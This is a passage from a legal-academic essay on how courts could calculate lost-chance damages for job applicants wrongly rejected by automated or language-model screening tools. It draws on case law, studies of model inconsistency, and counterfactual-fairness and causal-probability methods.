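Courts apply the percentage to a sum of lost pay. Moore (2015), in *Howe v. City of Akron*, a case about promotion exams for firefighters in Ohio, explains how to work out that sum. A court first fixes the dates between which the person lost pay. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Lewis v. Chicago* implies that this period starts when the employer first uses the unlawful practice, but federal race discrimination law limits back pay to two years before the person complains to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that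 handles such complaints. The court then adds up what the person would have earned in the better job, including raises, pension rights and other benefits. It subtracts what they actually earned, or could have earned with reasonable effort, and normally adds interest.

Small choices in calculating back pay can cost a claimant a lot. The trial judge in Akron calculated back pay from April 2007, when the promotion list expired. Moore moved the start date back to May 2005, when the city first promoted people from the list. The trial judge had also left out interest and the annual raises that come with each rank.

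Front pay covers earnings lost after the judgment, when the court does not order the employer to hire or promote the person. Suppose a court decides Ana's case two years after the job would have started. Of her $36,000 in lost earnings, $24,000 is back pay and $12,000 is front pay. At 10%, she receives $2,400 and $1,200. The court adds interest to the first sum and discounts the second because she receives it early. It has to subtract her other earnings before it takes 10%, because taking 10% of the salary first and then subtracting those earnings would leave her with nothing.

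The trial judge in *Biondo* awarded 12 years of front pay, but the Seventh Circuit held that front pay must end at the next fair opportunity for promotion, which was the first exam for the next rank after the 2002 trial. A firefighter who failed that exam could no longer blame the discrimination. This limit also gave the firefighters a reason to keep competing, whereas the trial judge's award almost guaranteed them the higher salary until they retired.

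Dennis (2004), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Albright v. City of New Orleans*, reached the opposite conclusion, though the opinion is unpublished and has little force as precedent. New Orleans had passed over 35 white police officers in a round of promotions in March 1995. The city wanted to count their losses only until the next round, that October, or the next exam. Dennis replied that the officers could never compete in the March round again, so the loss of that chance was permanent. The court still reduced the awards of officers who had since been promoted.

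The New Orleans approach measures the loss more accurately, while the Chicago limit makes more sense as an incentive to apply again. Suppose Ana's employer holds a fair round for similar posts six months after the judgment, and she again has a 10% chance. The Chicago rule would stop her front pay at that point, cutting it from $1,200 to $600. But with both chances she would have had a 19% probability of holding a post after the second round, and with only the second she has 10%. She is still 9 percentage points worse off for the last six months, which is worth $540.

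### Other American courts

Moore wrote in 2015 that only the Seventh Circuit used the lost-chance method for back pay when a neutral-looking practice had disadvantaged a protected group. Akron wanted to cut the lieutenant candidates' awards by 67% and the captain candidates' by 71%, arguing that most of them would not have been promoted even in a fair process. Moore left the question to a new trial, which never took place. The city paid $1.04 million in back pay and interest, according to the Akron Beacon Journal's *Ohio firefighters reach settlement in promotion suit*.

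Moore also noted that Paul Secunda, a law professor, had objected in 2005 that the method neglects the public purpose of discrimination law and gives defence lawyers another way to confuse the fact-finder. His concern about deterrence has some force where a claimant had a 70% chance and would have received full damages under the usual rule, but much less where every claimant had a small chance, because the usual rule would then award them nothing and deter nobody.

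Several courts reach similar results through what they call a pro rata award, which divides the value of the lost posts equally among the people who might have won them. *Dougherty v. Barry* (Ginsburg, 1989) concerned eight white firefighters and two promotions. The trial judge had paid all eight as if each had been promoted. Ginsburg, a future Supreme Court justice then on the appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that only five had sued in time. She told the trial judge to split the value of the two posts among those five, so each received 40% of the value of one promotion.

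The Miami police unlawfully filled one post as lieutenant and one as sergeant. Marcus (1999), in *United States v. City of Miami*, explains that 23 eligible candidates missed the lieutenant post and 12 the sergeant post. The final choice depended on interviews, not exam scores, so no one could say who would have been chosen. The trial judge gave all 35 full awards, which would have cost around $9 million for two posts worth little more than $500,000. Marcus instead ordered 1/23 of a full award for each lieutenant candidate and 1/12 for each sergeant candidate. In a contrary decision from 1996, another appeals court let a teacher keep full back pay although she had only a 50% chance of retaining her job. Marcus distinguished that case partly because 50% is so close to the usual standard of proof.

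Equal shares are simple, but they treat the best and worst candidates alike. The New Orleans court used the same chance for everyone of the same rank but adjusted the value of the promotion for each officer. Of the 121 officers eligible to become sergeants, 13 (10.7%) succeeded, compared with one of the 90 white officers (1.1%). The court treated the difference, 9.6 percentage points, as the lost chance. For promotion to lieutenant, the lost chance was 14.6 points. The court multiplied these figures by what promotion would have been worth to each officer, given their age, length of service and later career. The awards ranged from $404.71 to $28,797.04.

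### Percentages in British tribunals

British employment tribunals have used percentages since the 1990s, when servicewomen dismissed for becoming pregnant brought claims against the Ministry of Defence. A tribunal had to decide how long each woman would have stayed in the forces. In *Ministry of Defence v Cannock and Others*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) decision, Morison (1994) said this called for a forecast from all the available material, with statistics a good place to start, and was unlike deciding which of two witnesses remembers an event correctly.

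Whether a woman would have gone back to work after having a baby is partly her own choice. Ordinary English courts decide what a claimant would have done on the balance of probabilities, as the solicitors' cases showed, but *Cannock* required tribunals to treat it as a chance. Under the same approach, a tribunal that thought Ana as likely to accept an offer as the average candidate, at 82%, would award her $3,600 instead of the $4,400 she could get in an ordinary court. According to XpertHR's *Chances approach may not be appropriate*, one tribunal soon doubted that the approach was right for past losses.

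Tribunals usually apply a percentage to reduce an award, because something else might have ended the job anyway. Curtis's *Counter factuals Dont reduce compensation without an evidential basis* lists the Employment Appeal Tribunal's principles, under which a tribunal tries to put the claimant where they would have been without the unlawful conduct and allows for the chance that the employer would have caused the same loss lawfully. In *Compton v Ministry of Defence*, the Employment Tribunal found an 80% chance that a disabled man would have kept his job until the end of 2019, and a 90% chance that the ministry would have lawfully dismissed him by a second date.

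Thompsons' *Correct assessment* describes the case of a Mr Shittu, whose employer had broken his contract. The EAT held that a tribunal may refuse to award any lost earnings, instead of making a percentage deduction, only if it is 100% confident that he would have resigned on the same date anyway. The tribunal was that confident, so he lost. Under a similar rule, if the employer in Ana's case showed that she would probably have failed the interview, that would reduce her damages but not eliminate them.

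Tribunals don't always have to use percentages. Hand (2013), in *Stroud Rugby Football Club v Monkman*, found nothing wrong with a judge deciding, without setting a percentage for future losses, that an unfairly dismissed employee would probably have accepted a job share. But Tayler (2026), in *Griffiths v Essex County Council*, held at the EAT in June 2026 that a tribunal had been wrong to award nothing for future earnings in a disability discrimination and unfair dismissal case. These claimants had already held their jobs, so tribunals could draw on work records that a rejected applicant doesn't have with the employer.

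### Three months' salary in Germany

German law instead caps compensation at a number of months' salary, an approach the European Court of Justice accepted only in part in *Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice* (1997). A man applied for a job that a property company had advertised for a woman, and the company never replied. The cap for discrimination in hiring was then three months' salary. The court accepted that cap for applicants who would not have got the job anyway because the person hired was better qualified. It rejected the cap for anyone who would have been hired, and it rejected a second German rule that capped the total at six months' salary when several applicants claimed. The employer has to prove that the applicant would not have been hired, because it holds all the applications.

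Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 kept the three-month cap for applicants who would have failed even in a fair selection. The cap applies to compensation for non-financial harm, such as the insult of discrimination. An applicant who would have been hired can also claim lost earnings.

Under this system, nobody has to decide whether Ana's chance was 5% or 15%. Even if the employer proved that she would have lost to better candidates, she could receive up to three months' pay, which exceeds $3,600 for any post paying more than $14,400 a year. But someone with a 1% chance could receive as much, and the employer's bill would grow with the number of people who sued rather than the number of jobs they had lost. The German rule also covers only discrimination, so it would not help an applicant excluded because of a misread date.

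## What would the system have decided without the fault?

A court that wants to compensate Ana for what she lost because of a misread date, rather than award a capped sum, must first decide what to compare her rejection with. Without the fault, the same tool might have scored her with the right date. If the tool relied on something unlawful, the employer might have removed that feature or trained a new tool without it. If the law required a human review, a person might have read her application. She could pass in one of these scenarios and fail in another, so the choice of scenario can decide her claim before anyone runs any software.

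### Choosing the alternative world

Common-law courts say they put claimants in the position they would have been in without the wrong, but they do not always do so. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, explains this as a rule with exceptions. Under the rule, either side may prove what would really have happened, and the court changes only the wrong and whatever follows from changing it. The court can't just delete the wrong, because something else would have happened in its place. In one of Teng's examples, a council negligently failed to prune some poplar trees. It had pruned them more than its duty required in earlier years, so the court could infer that it would have done so again.

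Lord Leggatt suggested a narrower approach in a minority judgment in a 2025 UK Supreme Court case. He would change the defendant's conduct only as far as the law requires, so a court should imagine a driver who did 40 in a 30 zone doing 30, not 29. Teng would start from the same assumption but let evidence displace it. The difference matters when an employer has skipped a human review. Suppose the quickest lawful review would send one in twenty low scorers to interview, but the employer's own reviewers are more thorough and usually send one in five. If one interviewee in ten gets the job, a low-scoring applicant has lost a 0.5% chance on Lord Leggatt's approach and a 2% chance on Teng's.

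When the fault is wrong data, the question is what the same tool would have decided with the right date. Ana can't base her claim on what the best software on the market would have decided, because the employer's choice of a crude keyword filter was not the fault. Neither side can assume that the employer knew then what it knows now.

Discrimination is harder, because removing a feature and retraining without it can give opposite results. Suppose a tool adds three points for each year of experience, subtracts two for each year since graduation, and adds a test result. An older applicant with 20 years' experience, who graduated 20 years ago and got 30 in the test, scores 50. A younger one with 5 years' experience, who graduated 5 years ago and got 50, scores 55. Without the graduation penalty, the older applicant leads by 90 to 65. But if the employer retrains the tool on the same past scores,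 and everyone in them has worked continuously since graduating, the new tool gives one point per year of experience, which is the original three points minus the two-point graduation penalty. The scores go back to 50 and 55.

Neither answer is satisfactory. The first tool gives experience a weight that made sense only alongside the penalty, while the second keeps the penalty in another form. Teng's exceptions help with the second, because a wrongdoer cannot reduce the damages by arguing that another wrong would have caused the same harm. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a careless driver injured a man's leg, and an armed robber later shot the same leg, which doctors had to amputate. The driver couldn't rely on the robbery to reduce the damages. Similarly, an employer shouldn't be able to rely on a retrained tool that would also have discriminated unlawfully. The employer could still rely on a lawful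 obstacle, such as the applicant not having a licence that the job required. Changing the applicant's recorded age or group instead of changing the tool raises other problems.

Another exception stops a defendant from arguing that it would have changed the law. The UK government made this argument after detaining people unlawfully, and the Supreme Court rejected it. If a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim, the argument that it would have tightened its eligibility rules should also fail.

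Fell and Field argue in *The Actual Loss Illusion* that actual loss is never a sufficient reason to compensate, and that courts also consider things such as the purpose of the duty that the defendant broke. In an old example they use, a careless driver injures someone on the way to the airport, and the victim misses a plane that crashes and kills everyone aboard. A full comparison would show that the driver saved the victim's life, but the victim can still claim medical costs. They also discuss a Canadian case in which a solicitor hid a conflict of interest from a client who was buying land. The client would not otherwise have bought the land, and lost money on a defective warehouse there, but the solicitor did not have to pay for the warehouse. Fell and Field suggest that the solicitor's duty was meant to protect the client from a bad bargain, not from poor engineering.

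On this reasoning, a lost interview falls well within the purpose of a duty to keep accurate data, which exists largely to prevent wrong decisions. It is less clear whether it falls within the purpose of a duty to tell applicants that software will score them. Ana might prove that, with such a notice, she would have rewritten her CV to suit the software and passed. A court could accept this and still hold that the notice exists to let people challenge decisions, not to help them tailor their CVs to the software.

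### Re-running the decision

Once the court has chosen the same tool with the right date, an expert can try to find out what it would have done:

1. Collect what the tool had on the day. This means Ana's original file, the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the cut-off, the other 499 applications with their scores, and the order in which the tool saw them.
2. Run her application with the fault still in it. The tool should reject her again, and if it doesn't, either something is missing or the tool's answers vary.
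3. Correct the date and nothing else.
4. Score her again, put the new score among the other applicants' original scores, and read her rank. If she is in the top 50, she passes.

Small departures from the original set-up can change the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs and found that the order of two CVs affects which one a model chooses. Versions of a model can also differ widely. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a slower version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified CV nearly 30 points lower on average than the faster version.

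Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) also left the other applicants' scores alone when they measured the effect of changing one line in a CV in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. This fits Teng's rule, because the wrong did not affect those scores. But it fails when the same fault affected many applicants, as it did at Publicjobs. Suppose Ana ranks 44th once the expert corrects her date, but 20 people below her would overtake her if the same fault were corrected for them. She would then rank 64th and would not have reached the interview.

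If the tool is a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same input, one run with the fault corrected gives a yes or no answer. But small changes to the input may still change that answer. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Laya, a small model that gave identical scores every time. Adding one line with a name or a personal detail to a CV pushed 12% to 24% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five, even when the line described the comparison group. An expert who retypes Ana's CV or converts it to another format might therefore get an answer that the tool would not have given on the day.

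### When the same CV gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a screener built on one may score the same CV differently each time. Some models let users reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Outputs can still vary at a temperature of zero, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) warns about its own hiring experiment. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this variation to hardware effects, such as how graphics chips process many tasks at once, and notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

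The best measurements for hiring come from Ul Haq and colleagues. They scored 572 CVs for 11 jobs, with 41 to 65 candidates for each, and did this seven times without changing anything. For each job, they took the five candidates with the highest average scores as a reference shortlist. In a typical run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3% of the people on those shortlists. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6%. JEV, a model that outputs a decision directly instead of writing text, left out 2.9%.

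The instability depends a lot on how the employer uses the scores. When Ul Haq and colleagues instead labelled every CV that scored at least 50 as a fit, only 1.7% of Sol's labels and 5.6% of Luna's differed from the CV's usual label. With a fixed pass mark, small changes in score matter only for people near the mark, whereas a place on a fixed-length shortlist also depends on everyone else's score. The language models' scores were often tied at the shortlist cut-off. Ana's employer interviews the top tenth of its applicants, about the same share as in this experiment, so the shortlist figures fit her case better. But they come from one collection of English-language CVs, and other models may be more consistent.

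*Fairness Is Not Enough* also found statistically significant changes across repeated ratings, in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns advice to students, points out that any variation lets two identical students get different recommendations, which makes a later audit unreliable.

A system's average performance can stay stable while its individual results change from run to run. In the software-testing experiment with GPT-5, the overall success rate stayed close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. A vendor's claim that its screener is consistently accurate is therefore little evidence that it would have treated one applicant the same way twice.

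Suppose Ana's employer used a language model. It rejects her in all 100 re-runs with the wrong date but passes her in 80 of 100 with the right date, so her chance of reaching the interview was about 80%. The other applicants keep their scores from the day because those random draws happened, whereas Ana's draw with the right date never did.

The 100 re-runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87% for the true pass rate. A thousand runs with 800 passes would narrow this to about 77% to 82%. The two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, since either could otherwise keep running the system until the figure suited it.

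The runs with the wrong date matter too. If the tool had also passed Ana in 80 of those, the fault made no difference to her chances and she was unlucky. If it had passed her in 40, the fault raised her risk of rejection from 20% to 60%. By the method Simons proposes for patients, the fault would then account for two thirds, not 80%, of her risk of rejection.

If a court treats the tool's decision as a past fact, Ana's 80% chance of passing counts as a pass, and she receives the full $3,600. If it treats passing as a chance, she receives 80% of that, or $2,880. Teng's account supports the first approach. He argues that courts need not care whether the world is predictable in principle, because they deal in probabilities and accept whatever one side proves to be more likely than not.

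There is a good argument for the second. Lord Hoffmann's point that a disease has definite causes does not carry over to a language model's random draw. Even a complete record could not show what the corrected draw would have been, because that draw never took place. The 80% is also a measured frequency, which most courts lack when they put a percentage on an interviewer's decision.

### When equally good tools disagree

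Variation between runs of one tool is different from disagreement between tools. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models are about equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. On a separate set of labelled CVs, Ul Haq and colleagues found that JEV, Luna and Sol each ranked a suitable CV above an unsuitable one about 64% of the time. But at the pass marks the researchers had set for each model, JEV and Luna passed 57% to 58% of the suitable candidates, while Sol passed 46%.

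In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs, although they had not been shown to be equally accurate. Disagreement is not always this high. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a scoring system estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built similarly accurate models, which agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

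Ana can't claim a lost chance just because another tool would have passed her, since her employer would still have used its own. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable or even necessary, because otherwise the same people would be rejected everywhere.

Disagreement between models becomes relevant when the tool was unlawful and the employer would have had to replace it. Nobody knows exactly which lawful tool the employer would have used instead. An expert could train 100 replacements on slightly different samples of the employer's data. If 65 of them passed Ana, that would be evidence that she had a 65% chance of passing. Singh and Castillo measure self-consistency, the probability that two models trained in the same way give a person the same answer. Here it would be 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from a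 coin toss.

The 65% deserves less trust than the 80% from the re-runs because it depends on which replacement tools the expert includes, whereas the re-runs repeat a random process that the employer actually used. An expert for the employer might include stricter tools and get 45%, which would fail the usual standard of proof. A court could reduce this problem by limiting the set to tools that the employer would plausibly have used, given its budget and data.

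Singh and Castillo propose a simpler rule, which gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the similarly accurate models. A lender could do something similar, because approving one loan takes nothing from other applicants. The rule would not work for 50 interview places, since far more than 50 people might be in the top 50 of at least one model.

Disagreement between tools can also matter very little when people make the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission,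 so an applicant with a wrong score might have lost almost nothing. But those officers reviewed every application and used no cut-off, whereas Ana's employer never looked at her application.

### What "had X been different" proves

Most rejected applicants can't re-run the system. At best they might receive a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you had one more year of experience, you would have reached the interview". Software typically produces these by changing an application until the result changes, often looking for the smallest change that works, and it doesn't need to examine the inside of the model.

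*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) considers how much a counterfactual explanation helps someone who wants to challenge a decision. An accurate explanation that cites a factor proves that changing that factor alone would have changed this tool's decision about this applicant, but not that using the factor was wrong. One example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who lost out on low-skill service jobs after personality tests. His complaint depended on the claim that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness caused the poor result and had too little to do with the work. Huang and Grote therefore see these explanations mainly as grounds for demanding a review, which requires less evidence than overturning a decision.

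An accurate explanation can also be useless, because many explanations can be true of the same decision. In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got the job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. The employer could truthfully give him only the first explanation. Checking every possibility soon requires many tests, because changing sex or race alone might not reveal discrimination. A tool might, for example, reject women and Black applicants only when they compete with white men. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test.

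Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would discover the mistake only if the explanation happened to include that ratio and gave a limit she already met. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record, correct it and run the application again. Similarly, if Ana had eight years' experience, "Had you had three years' experience, you would have passed" would alert her to the error, but "Had you had a doctorate, you would have passed" would not.

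A language model can decide the same application differently each time it runs, so even an explanation that is right for one run may reflect chance. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a line giving a candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin, or a name suggesting one of them, Sol dropped between 3.7% and 14.8% of its original top five. Rerunning it on unchanged input had altered 18.3% of its shortlists. So if an applicant passes once after changing one detail, that is only weak evidence that the detail mattered. Showing a difference takes many runs of both versions of the application. The runs also need to use the model version that rejected the applicant, because an update can make an explanation false.

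Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the tool their own questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. They accept that the number of questions needs a limit, because people could use unlimited answers to copy the model or uncover other people's data. With ten questions, Ana could discover that the date mattered, but ten would be too few to value her claim, since eight passes in ten are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

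## Can counterfactual fairness methods estimate what an applicant would have received?

An expert can correct a wrong date and re-run the tool, but if the tool excluded Ana because she is a woman, there is no corrected record to enter. The expert has to estimate how a man otherwise like Ana would have done, and such a man is hard to define because being a woman may have affected her work history as well as her score. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since 2017 under the name of counterfactual fairness, the condition that a decision about a person would be the same had that person belonged to another group. They wanted to test and design software, but a version of their calculation can produce a figure for damages.

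### Working out Ana's chance

The calculation starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations describing which variables cause which. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes this idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model includes recorded variables, such as sex, experience and test results, and hidden background variables, such as talent or luck, which nothing else in the model causes. Each recorded variable has an equation that computes it from other variables, so the values of the background variables determine all the rest. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, a researcher replaces its equation with the chosen value and solves the remaining equations again.

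Suppose two equations describe Ana's case:

- Years of experience = 10, minus 2 for a woman, plus a personal component.
- Score = 5 × years of experience, plus marks for written answers, minus 10 for a woman.

The two missing years reflect career breaks, and the ten-point deduction is the tool's own discrimination. Written answers earn 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 marks, all equally common among men and women. An applicant needs 70 points to be among the 50 people interviewed. Ana has eight years' experience, and nobody kept her marks for the written answers. Kusner and colleagues describe three steps:

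1. Infer the hidden traits (researchers call this abduction). Ana's eight years are exactly what the first equation gives a woman with a personal component of zero. Her score was 30 plus her marks. She was rejected, so her marks were 10, 20 or 30, each equally likely.
2. Change the group (action). Put "man" in both equations.
3. Recompute (prediction). Experience rises to ten years and the score to 50 plus her marks. She would pass with 20 or 30 marks but not with 10, so her chance of passing is two in three.

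If a court treats passing the tool as a chance, Ana's award is two thirds of $3,600, or $2,400. If it decides on the balance of probabilities that she would have passed, she gets the full $3,600.

This figure is only as reliable as the equations, and no amount of data can fully confirm them. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and they regard such models as provisional conjectures. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) shows why this matters for individuals. A randomised trial can reveal the average result under each condition, but nobody sees the same person under both. The employer's records might show that women have two years' less experience on average. Every woman could have lost two years, or half could have lost four years and the rest none. In the second case,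 Ana would certainly have passed had she been a man if she was one of the women who lost four years, and would have had a 33% chance if she wasn't.

### The 2017 definition

In the formal definition, A is the person's group, X is everything else on record, U stands for the background variables and Ŷ is the decision. A tool is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision y and every other group a′:

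P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷₐ is the decision with the group set to a, and Ŷₐ′ is the decision with the group changed to a′. Both sides of the formula describe the same person, who actually belongs to group a and has record x. The formula therefore compares Ana with a recomputed version of herself, not with a man who has the same CV. Before anyone knows the result, Ana has a 40% chance of passing, because she needs 40 or 50 marks. As a man she would need only 20 or more, which gives an 80% chance, so the tool fails the test.

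Removing group membership from the data does not guarantee fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car's colour overcharges them. In a simple linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate aggressive driving from taste in cars and charge everyone fairly.

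The researchers tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. One model also used race and sex, and a second left them out. Two fair models used only hidden traits, such as a student's underlying knowledge, that the researchers assumed were independent of race and sex. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with everything included, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.929 and 0.918 for the fair models, only 5% to 6% higher than with everything included. Leaving out race and sex did not make the predictions fair with respect to race, while sex made little difference in any model. But the researchers judged fairness by assuming that one of their own causal models was true, so the experiment shows how the method behaves if its assumptions hold, not whether they do.

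### From a fairness test to a damages figure

The fairness formula ignores the fact that the tool rejected the claimant, which matters a great deal to her. Of 100 women with Ana's record, the tool would reject 60. If they were men, 80 of the 100 would pass, so 40 of the 60 rejected women would have passed. The fairness test finds a gap of 40 percentage points, but a damages claim requires the share of rejected women who would have passed, which is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

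Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of their formula that takes the actual decision into account. They prefer to leave the decision out because a designer building a new tool doesn't have one yet, but they accept that including it is useful for assessing an existing process. They call the version that includes it the "probability of sufficiency", although it matches what Pearl calls the probability of necessity.

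Some later methods start from the complainant. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares past applicants who resemble the complainant with others who resemble the version of her that the three steps produce. The difference between the two groups' rejection rates measures the discrimination, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could explain that difference. By this measure, a tool can discriminate against someone even though it is counterfactually fair, and a tool that is not counterfactually fair may not discriminate against her. Huang and Grote note that showing an applicant would have succeeded as a member of another group does not show discrimination against her whole group.

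An estimate for damages also has to treat luck differently. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) works out a person's hidden trait but redraws the random influences on their record, such as a noisy neighbour who disturbed their homework. That suits a designer who wants a general rule. In Ana's case, drawing new marks for her written answers would raise her chance of passing had she been a man from 67% to 80%. But a court should keep her actual marks, because the discrimination did not affect them.

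### Which differences the law treats as wrongful

The two-in-three figure also assumes that the employer must pay for everything that followed from Ana being a woman, including the two years of experience she lost before she applied. If the expert removes only the tool's deduction, Ana keeps her eight years and her score is 40 plus her marks. She then passes only with 30 marks, a chance of one in three. That chance is worth $1,200 if the court multiplies the chances, and nothing if it applies the balance of probabilities. The two-in-three figure reflects the total effect of being a woman, while the one-in-three figure reflects only the effect along the direct path from sex to score.

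Researchers often illustrate the difference with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university accepted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments, women did about as well as men, but more of them applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. If choosing a department is up to the applicant, the university did nothing wrong and a rejected woman lost nothing. The original study, quoted by Loftus and colleagues, complicates that conclusion with its finding that women "are shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded fields. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-dependent version of their definition, in which the user decides which routes from group membership to decision are unfair.

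The law settles part of that choice for an employer. A deduction for being a woman is plainly unlawful. Crediting years of experience looks neutral, so in the United States Ana would have to challenge it as disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes how such a case proceeds. The applicant shows that the policy harms her group more. The employer can reply that it is "job-related" and consistent with business necessity, though lawyers have long disagreed about how much that covers. The applicant can still win by offering an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less harm.

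If the employer justifies the experience requirement, Ana's figure is 33%. If it can't, 67% may still be wrong, because the lawful alternative might have been a tool that gave less weight to experience rather than one that credited her with two extra years. An expert would then have to model that tool. Either figure would fall if the deduction had affected other women. For example, correcting their scores might raise the cut-off to 75, leaving Ana a one-in-three chance on the broad approach and none on the narrow one.

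Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, separate these two approaches. They simulated an admissions committee that favoured men, in a world where women also had less help preparing for the test, and trained ordinary software on 5,000 of its decisions. The software gave a woman who scored 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. Their equal-opportunity version holds the test score fixed and averages the predictions for the two sexes, which gives both applicants 77% (a simple average of the rounded figures would be 75.5%). Another version, equivalent to counterfactual fairness, also allows for the unequal preparation and gives the woman 78% and the man 76%.

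Wang and colleagues link the equal-opportunity version to disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, and the other version to disparate impact. The second link is only approximate, because under disparate impact law an employer can keep a job-related test even if women had less chance to prepare for it.

Their example also allows two measures of the woman's loss. She lost 17 percentage points if the committee should have treated her as it treated men, or ten if it should have ignored sex altogether. On a place worth $10,000, that is $1,700 or $1,000. The smaller figure makes more sense where places are limited, since a committee that gave every woman a man's chance would admit too many people.

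### The probability of necessity

The figure Ana needs is called the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its suspected cause, given that both happened. It expresses the but-for test as a probability, and a claimant who has to meet the balance of probabilities needs a PN above 50%.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much data can reveal about it without a full set of equations. Let p₁ be the rejection rate among people affected by a fault and p₀ the rate among people who were not. If nothing else that matters for the outcome differs between the two groups, then:

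(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower limit is zero if p₀ is higher than p₁. Nobody can narrow the range without making further assumptions.

A well-known hiring experiment illustrates the limits. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2004 study in which researchers randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on CVs. The white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Suppose the callback rates were 6% and 9%. Of 100 applications with Black-sounding names, employers reject 94. At least three of those would have got a callback with a white-sounding name, because the total has to rise from six to nine. At most nine would have, because nine is the total with white-sounding names. The PN, here the share of rejected applications that would have got a callback with a white-sounding name, is therefore between 3/94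 and 9/94, or about 3% to 10%.

Even blatant discrimination can account for only a small share of rejections when employers reject nearly everyone. If a callback is worth $3,600, as an interview was to Ana, the average loss per rejected applicant is about $115 to $345.

When a fault makes rejection certain, the range narrows to a single value. If Ana would have reached the interview without the fault, the fault raised her chance of missing the post from 90% to 100%. Both limits are then 10%, the lost chance that gives her $3,600.

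When a fault only reduces someone's chance, the PN differs from the lost chance. For the candidate whose wrong score cut the chance of being hired from 60% to 40%, the PN lies between one third, the same share that Simons's method gives, and 100%. It is exactly one third if the fault never helps anyone, an assumption called monotonicity. That assumption is reasonable for an error that lowers one person's score, so a court could safely use a third. It is less safe for discrimination by many different recruiters, because a few may favour the group that most of them reject.

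Some courts have turned these limits into a rule of thumb. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a 2004 case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required proof that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. Tian and Pearl call such a rule conservative because a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%, but the probability can also be that high when the risk rises by less. The rule would not work in hiring, because an employer may reject 90% of applicants anyway, and no fault could double that rate.

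Combining experimental and observational data can narrow the range a lot. In a contrived example, Tian and Pearl consider a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity (PN) appears to be only 12.5%. But among patients who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 takers died and 28 of 1,000 non-takers. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The non-takers account for all 28, so no takers would have died without the drug, and it must have killed both who did. A hiring dispute could supply both kinds of data, with re-runs of the tool as the experiment and the employer's past decisions as the observations. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*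 (2026) narrows the range in another way, by using whatever is known about some of the causal links.

### When the causes are in doubt

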